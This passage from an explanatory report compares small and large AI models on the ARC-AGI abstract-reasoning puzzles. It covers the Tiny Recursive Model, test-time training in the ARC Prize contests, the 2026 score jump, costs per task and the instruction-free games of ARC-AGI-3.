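The exams of early 2027 will offer a cleaner test, because the version of VibeThinker-3B that people have already downloaded cannot have trained on them. A single AIME would not be enough, since a fall from 94% to 84% would be a difference of only three questions. Adding two other competitions of about 30 questions each would bring the standard error for a model at 93% to under 3 points. A tester would need to run rival models on the same questions with the same token limit, and report scores both for a single attempt and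 for any method that combines several. VibeThinker's 97.1% with claim checking draws on 32 solutions, so it should be compared with scores from rivals that also had 32.

Evidence of general ability also has to come from several kinds of task, preferably with private questions. Artificial Analysis provides much of this for MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B by testing it on the same nine benchmarks as its rivals and publishing how many tokens it generates. It scored 3 points below the larger K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B, which generates about a seventh more tokens per task. This comparison is more useful for choosing between the two models than a claim of gold-medal performance in mathematics.

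## What do the ARC puzzles show about size and abstract reasoning?

The ARC puzzles test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. They require almost no stored knowledge, and the official scores come from hidden puzzles. This removes two common problems in comparing small models with large ones. Networks of about 7 million parameters solve nearly half the puzzles in the first version, but only after training on each puzzle's examples. They do much worse on the second version, where the winning score in a yearly contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The best-documented of the new high scores came from a large model made to fit on limited hardware.

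### How a puzzle works

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts at producing its output. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

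Here is an invented example on very small grids, with digits for colours and 0 for black:

```
First pair            Second pair           Test

2 0 0     0 0 0       0 4 0     0 0 0       5 0 0
0 0 3  →  0 0 0       0 0 0  →  0 4 0       0 0 6  →  ?
0 0 0     2 0 3       0 1 0     0 1 0       5 0 0
```

The first pair suggests that every coloured cell moves to the bottom row. The second pair shows that this is not quite right, because the 4 stops on top of the 1. A rule that fits both pairs is that coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom or another coloured cell. In the test grid, the lower 5 stays where it is, the upper 5 lands on top of it, and the 6 falls to the bottom:

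```
0 0 0
5 0 0
5 0 6
```

All nine cells of a 3 × 3 grid have to be right. Ten colours can fill that grid in a billion ways, so random guessing will almost never work.

Chollet defines general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently and to solve problems that neither a system's designers nor its training prepared it for. Ordinary exams miss this ability, because a high score may only show that a model has practised a lot. To measure it, Chollet gave each ARC puzzle its own rule, and the solver needs only ideas that children pick up by about the age of four, such as objects, counting, and inside and outside.

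### Three versions

| Version | Published | What the solver does | How people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Completes grids | Two testers scored 97% and 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Completes grids with more complex rules | At least two non-expert testers solved each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Plays games without instructions | First-time players set the standard for 100% |

The games in the third version work very differently from the grid puzzles. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe them in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but gets no explanation of what the objects are or how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs for each level compared with people new to the game.

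ARC-AGI-2 has three sets of 120 test puzzles: public, semi-private and private. Anyone can download the public set. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, keeps the other two hidden, but it has sent the semi-private puzzles to commercial models, so they could have leaked. Scores on the private set decide the ARC Prize contest. Each puzzle is worth about 0.8 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points.

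### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of 2025, with 27M parameters, was the first very small model to attract attention on ARC. It passes information back and forth between two networks, one of which updates more often than the other, an idea its designers took from neuroscience. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced it with a simpler and better design, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single two-layer network with 7M parameters.

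The network works with three things. The first is x, the input grid together with a learned label for the puzzle. The second is y, its current answer. The third is z, a latent state, which is a list of numbers for each cell that serves as scratch paper. In the standard version, one round goes as follows:

1. The network computes a new z from x, y and the old z, and does this six times in a row.
2. The same network computes a new y from z and the old y.
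3. It repeats steps 1 and 2 until it has done them three times.
4. An output layer turns y into a complete grid.

The next round starts from the y and z that the last one produced, so the network can revise any cell of its answer. It has up to 16 rounds. Each repetition of steps 1 and 2 uses the two layers seven times, so the full computation is

2 layers × 7 uses × 3 repetitions × 16 rounds = 672 layers

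deep. Looped language models get extra depth in the same way, but the smaller Ouro model has 200 times as many parameters as TRM.

During training, the network gets a correction after every round, a method called deep supervision, so it learns to improve whatever answer it has so far. Calculating corrections through all 672 layers would take too much memory, so training traces errors back only through the last repetition in each round. The network also learns to predict whether its answer is right, which lets training move on early from puzzles the network has solved.

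ARC has only about a thousand puzzles to learn from, so Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 variants of each by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids. At test time, TRM also answers up to 1,000 variants of a puzzle, and only its most common answers are scored.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network that answers directly | 27M | 21.0% | 0.0% |
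| HRM | 27M | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7M | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Undisclosed | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7T | 66.7% | 16.0% |

TRM beat several well-known reasoning models of 2025, but not Grok 4. Its own scores come from the public test puzzles.

The larger network performed worse. On a set of very hard Sudokus with only 1,000 training puzzles, a four-layer version solved 79.5%, while a two-layer version solved 87.4% with about the same amount of computation. Adding experts, as in a mixture-of-experts model, lowered accuracy further. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning the rule behind them. If so, the tiny network's advantage comes from the shortage of data and may disappear with more data.

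### Where the accuracy comes from

Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an ARC Prize Foundation analysis that found HRM's two-speed design hardly mattered. HRM scored 39.0%, compared with 35.7% with an ordinary network in place of that design. Correcting the answer over many rounds mattered much more, raising the score from 19% to 39%.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, ran similar tests on a version of TRM that the foundation had trained to check the original results. They counted only one final answer per puzzle:

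| Test condition | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Normal use, with a vote over 1,000 variants | 40.00% |
| A single answer to the original puzzle | 29.25% |
| A vote after only the first recursion step | 38.25% |
| A blank or wrong puzzle label | 0.00% |

More than a quarter of the score depends on the vote. The third result is more surprising, because the network is designed to refine its answer repeatedly, yet it reaches nearly all of its accuracy after one step. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the repeated corrections may help mainly during training.

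On Sudoku, by contrast, more rounds help. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) found that a similar network solved 85.1% of the hard Sudokus with 8 rounds, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64. This is probably because every Sudoku has the same rules, so the difficulty is in applying them to a new grid. The hard part of an ARC puzzle is finding the rule, which TRM has already done in training before it sees the test grid.

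Glass and colleagues also simplified TRM further. Their version, STRM, has a single state instead of a separate y and z. After each use of the network, every number in the state changes by the formula

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network output

where a varies from one number to another. If a is 1, the output replaces the old value completely. If a is 1/13, the value moves only a thirteenth of the way. STRM reads its answer only from the slower half of the numbers, so a passing idea has to persist for a while before it affects the answer. With this design, the score rose to 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The second gain is smaller than one puzzle.

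The averaging seems to work by preventing memorisation. Without it, the network solved over 99% of its training Sudokus but only 55% of new ones. Glass and colleagues mention a larger related model, the Universal Reasoning Model, which has four layers and trained for twice as long as TRM. It scored 53.8% and 16.0%, so two layers are probably not the best choice for ARC when the network trains for longer.

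### Training on the test puzzles' examples

TRM scores zero with a wrong label because of how it is trained. Its training data includes the example pairs of the test puzzles, but not the test answers. During training, the network stores what it learns about a puzzle's rule in the puzzle's label. At test time, it receives a new grid and the label but no examples, so without the right label it lacks the information needed to solve the puzzle, as a person would without the examples.

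One objection is therefore that TRM needs further training before it can attempt a new puzzle, while a language model can attempt one after reading the examples once. The original training run took about three days on four H100 graphics cards, or 288 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $576, or $1.44 for each of the 400 test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Another objection is that TRM can only do ARC puzzles, while the language models it beat can also translate a letter or debug a program.

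Training on the examples is fair, because every solver gets them and the task is to work out the rule from those two or three pairs. The comparison with language models is still uneven, because TRM was trained on a thousand similar puzzles and can adjust its parameters to each new one, while the language models in the table were run with fixed parameters.

An off-the-shelf small language model does badly on this kind of puzzle. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 9B at medium reasoning effort, with three examples and one attempt per puzzle. The model scored 8.5% on 50 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 5.5% on 50 new rules that Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote. The first score is far below TRM's single-answer score of 29.25%, although Qwen has over a thousand times as many parameters. The samples are small, but practice on the format and training on the examples evidently help a great deal.

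Recursion may not be needed. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small, ordinary transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It writes its answer token by token, like a language model. Like TRM, it has a learned label for each puzzle and trains on the test puzzles' examples. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as TRM. The whole run cost about 0.17 cents per test puzzle. Vakde also notes that every concept in the test puzzles occurs in the training puzzles, so a solver has to recombine familiar ideas more than invent new ones.

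CompressARC goes further by learning only from the puzzle it is solving. Chollet and colleagues report that it has only 76,000 parameters and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. It starts each puzzle with random parameters and trains for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a rule explaining all the examples takes less space to write down than the grids themselves. In the falling example above, the rule "cells fall" and the input grids are enough to reconstruct every output.

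Even a program with no neural network can find some of the rules. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot, which searches for short programs that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, more than TRM, using 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. Its designers gave it pattern-matchers for ideas such as objects and symmetry, which a network would have to learn. A low score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence of general reasoning, since a fast search with a few well-chosen concepts can achieve it.

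### The contest and test-time training

The ARC Prize contest favours small models because entries run on fixed hardware without internet access and so cannot call a commercial model. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) gives the limits for ARC-AGI-2 as four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards with 24 GB each, and 12 hours for 240 hidden puzzles. An entry therefore has to fit into 96 GB and has an average of three minutes per puzzle.

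Entries based on test-time training took the top places in 2024 and 2025. This means updating a model's parameters on the examples in a test puzzle before answering it. TRM does something similar for all the puzzles at once, while the contest entries start from a pretrained language model and adapt it to one puzzle at a time:

1. The program hides one of the example pairs and treats it as a practice test. With three pairs, this gives three practice puzzles.
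2. It multiplies them by rotating, reflecting and recolouring. Eight orientations and ten colourings of each make 240.
3. The model trains on these for a short time, usually by adjusting a small set of added parameters while its own stay fixed.
4. It answers the real test, and the program throws the added parameters away.

In 2024, when the contest still used ARC-AGI-1, a team called the ARChitects scored 53.5% this way with an 8B model that NVIDIA had pruned from a 12B one. Their program searched for every grid to which the model gave more than a minimum probability, instead of sampling answers at random. If the minimum is 10%, for example, there can be at most ten such grids. The program then put the puzzle in other orientations and preferred the grid that had a high probability in all of them, because a correct answer stays correct when it is rotated along with the puzzle.

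Scores fell in 2025 because the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 were harder. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won with 24.03% on the private set. They fine-tuned a 4B Qwen3 model on 3.26 million samples, most of them variants of synthetic puzzles, and then trained it again on each test puzzle. ARC Prize puts the cost at $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a model that fills in a whole grid and then revises it.

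A 4B model thus scored about five times as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 4.9%. But by the end of the year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken it, scoring 31% with no special training on the test puzzles, at a cost of $0.81 per task.

### The jump of 2026

Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the team name Fields Model, won in December 2026 with a score of 91.25%, and three other teams also passed 85% on the private set (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen's system ran offline on hidden puzzles (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Neither article gives the model's size, so evidence on whether small models caused the jump has to come from other entries.

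The clearest evidence comes from a system that Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. It scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that Frieder lists at 176B parameters. This leaderboard uses the semi-private puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, so the score is not directly comparable with Chen's.

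At 16 bits each, 176B parameters would take up 352 GB, nearly four times the memory that the contest allows. Frieder's system removes some of the experts and stores the remaining parameters in 3 bits each. At 3 bits, even the full model would take up only about 66 GB. Further training with a teacher model repairs some of the damage caused by this compression. Several copies of the model then work on each puzzle separately, writing programs to turn the input grids into the output grids and testing them on the examples. Another stage reviews their solutions and revises the answers.

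Nguyen and Trinh used the same base model and list it as having 125B parameters, of which 6B are active per token, so the contest hardware can run it quickly once it fits into memory.

Nguyen and Trinh compared it with two smaller models within the same hardware limits:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's Qwen3 4B, with more training | 4B | 4B | 33.06% |
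| Qwen3.8 27B | 27B | 27B | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, pruned | 125B before pruning | 6B | 56.67% |

The score rises with total size, but the methods also differ. After test-time training, the 4B model writes the answer grid directly. The other two reason at length and write programs to check their answers. The 27B model began at 26.81%, below the 4B model's score, and most of its improvement came from better use of the 12 hours. For example, every test grid got one long attempt before any got a second.

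Pruning the largest model helped partly by freeing memory on the graphics cards. With 512 experts per layer, the cards could hold the intermediate results for 0.55 million tokens. Cutting the experts to 296 per layer and compressing some of those results raised this to 1.96 million tokens, so the model could work on more puzzles at once.

Frieder's score is 30 points higher than Nguyen and Trinh's with the same base model, so total size cannot explain all of the jump. Frieder credits many complementary choices, including reinforcement learning and faster text generation. Still, this kind of system may need a larger model to be worthwhile, because testing and revising programs helps little unless the model can already write mostly correct ones.

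Much smaller networks also improved in 2026, though not nearly as much. Faisal mentions a 76M model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The best single run of Nguyen and Trinh's 4B model scored 34.86%. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the 4B model has over 50 times as many parameters, and nearly all of its original training was on language. That language training seems to help little when networks write the answer grid directly.

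More training data did not always help either. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, and checked that no two rules behaved alike. Training the 4B model on these puzzles did not improve it, while training on 1,920 real puzzles raised its mean score from 28.96% to 31.72%. The generated puzzles looked quite different from the real ones. In the public test set, 70% of outputs have the same shape as the input, compared with only 10% in the generated puzzles. NVARC's model had already trained on millions of synthetic samples, so the result is weak evidence on whether synthetic puzzles help a model that has seen none.

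### What the scores cost

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task, because the foundation regards efficiency as part of intelligence. The systems below are not all from the same month, and they did not all face the same puzzles:

| System | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakde's small transformer | ARC-AGI-1, public | 44% | $0.0017 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | ARC-AGI-1 | 34.2% | $0.040 |
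| AlexNot, no neural network | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.3% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC, 4B | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, highest effort | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 42.4% | $0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's program | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |

On ARC-AGI-1, tiny specialist models are far cheaper than language models with similar scores. *BDH-CQ* (2026) presents a 150M-parameter network trained on ARC-style puzzles and reports a cost of 0.07 cents per task, about 1/57 of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

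On ARC-AGI-2, Qwen3.8 27B scores 22.8% at low effort and 42.4% at its highest. A program from the company Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro check and refine its solutions raised that model's score by 23 points, but increased the cost almost fortyfold. Longer thinking can also be wasted. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

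The 2026 contest entries must be much cheaper than Poetiq's. If NVARC's $0.20 covered the full 12 hours in 2025, an entry that uses the same hardware for the same time costs about the same, whatever its score. In that case, a compressed open-weight model could solve more than 85% of the hidden puzzles for less than it cost to run Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% about a year earlier. This does not include the cost of developing the system or training its base model.

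### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, because the player has to explore before it can even guess the goal. Frontier models were almost helpless at first but improved very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Best verified frontier model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

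The September result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which puts the run's cost at $26,000. The December figure comes from Faisal.

Medium-sized and compressed models stayed surprisingly close to the frontier. Entries to the ARC-AGI-3 contest also run offline. According to ARC Prize, the Tufa Labs entry that won a mid-year prize ran Qwen3.6 27B. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt performance. The company won the final contest in December with 72.56%. Frieder's system, again using the compressed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics card. The system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, so it can learn a game without changing the model's parameters.

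Those scores are near the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra gets in ARC Prize's standard set-up, but they do not show that the compressed model reasons as well. Contest teams build their software for these games, whereas the standard set-up is the same for every model. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% when OpenAI's own software lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. A similar change raises Gemini 4 Argon's score from 49.8% to 97.5%. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games even more, from 13.33% to 95.35%, by having it write each game's rules as a program, test the program and plan with it.

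The parameters stayed the same in each of these cases, so a model's memory between moves and its way of testing ideas can matter more than a large difference in size. A comparison of small and large models on ARC-AGI-3 would have to give both the same software, and preferably also test each with the software that works best for it.

### How general is the reasoning?

Chollet and colleagues argue that the reasoning of frontier models, unlike human reasoning, still depends on how well their training covers a subject. They want methods that separate reasoning from knowledge. TRM seems to move toward this, because it finds rules in grids without any knowledge of language or the world.

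But TRM is tied even more closely to the subject it was trained on than a language model is. A network trained on ARC must be retrained from scratch for Sudoku, and the best design also differs between tasks. The version that solves 87.4% of the hard Sudokus mixes information between cells in a fixed pattern. That version scores only 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and solves none of the 30 × 30 mazes, while the other version scores 44.6% and 85.3%. Small changes in the data also matter. Glass and colleagues found that the original code gave wrong paths for many of its rotated training mazes, and correcting them raised TRM's best maze score to 94.5%.

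The tiny networks therefore show that a few million parameters can hold the rules of many grid puzzles and apply them to new grids, but not that a network of that size can handle a different kind of problem without new training. The compressed contest models can write programs for grids and also play unfamiliar games, but that flexibility came from training a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Nobody has yet published a 4B model that does both at a similar level, and contest teams had little reason to look for one because a much larger model already fits on the permitted hardware.
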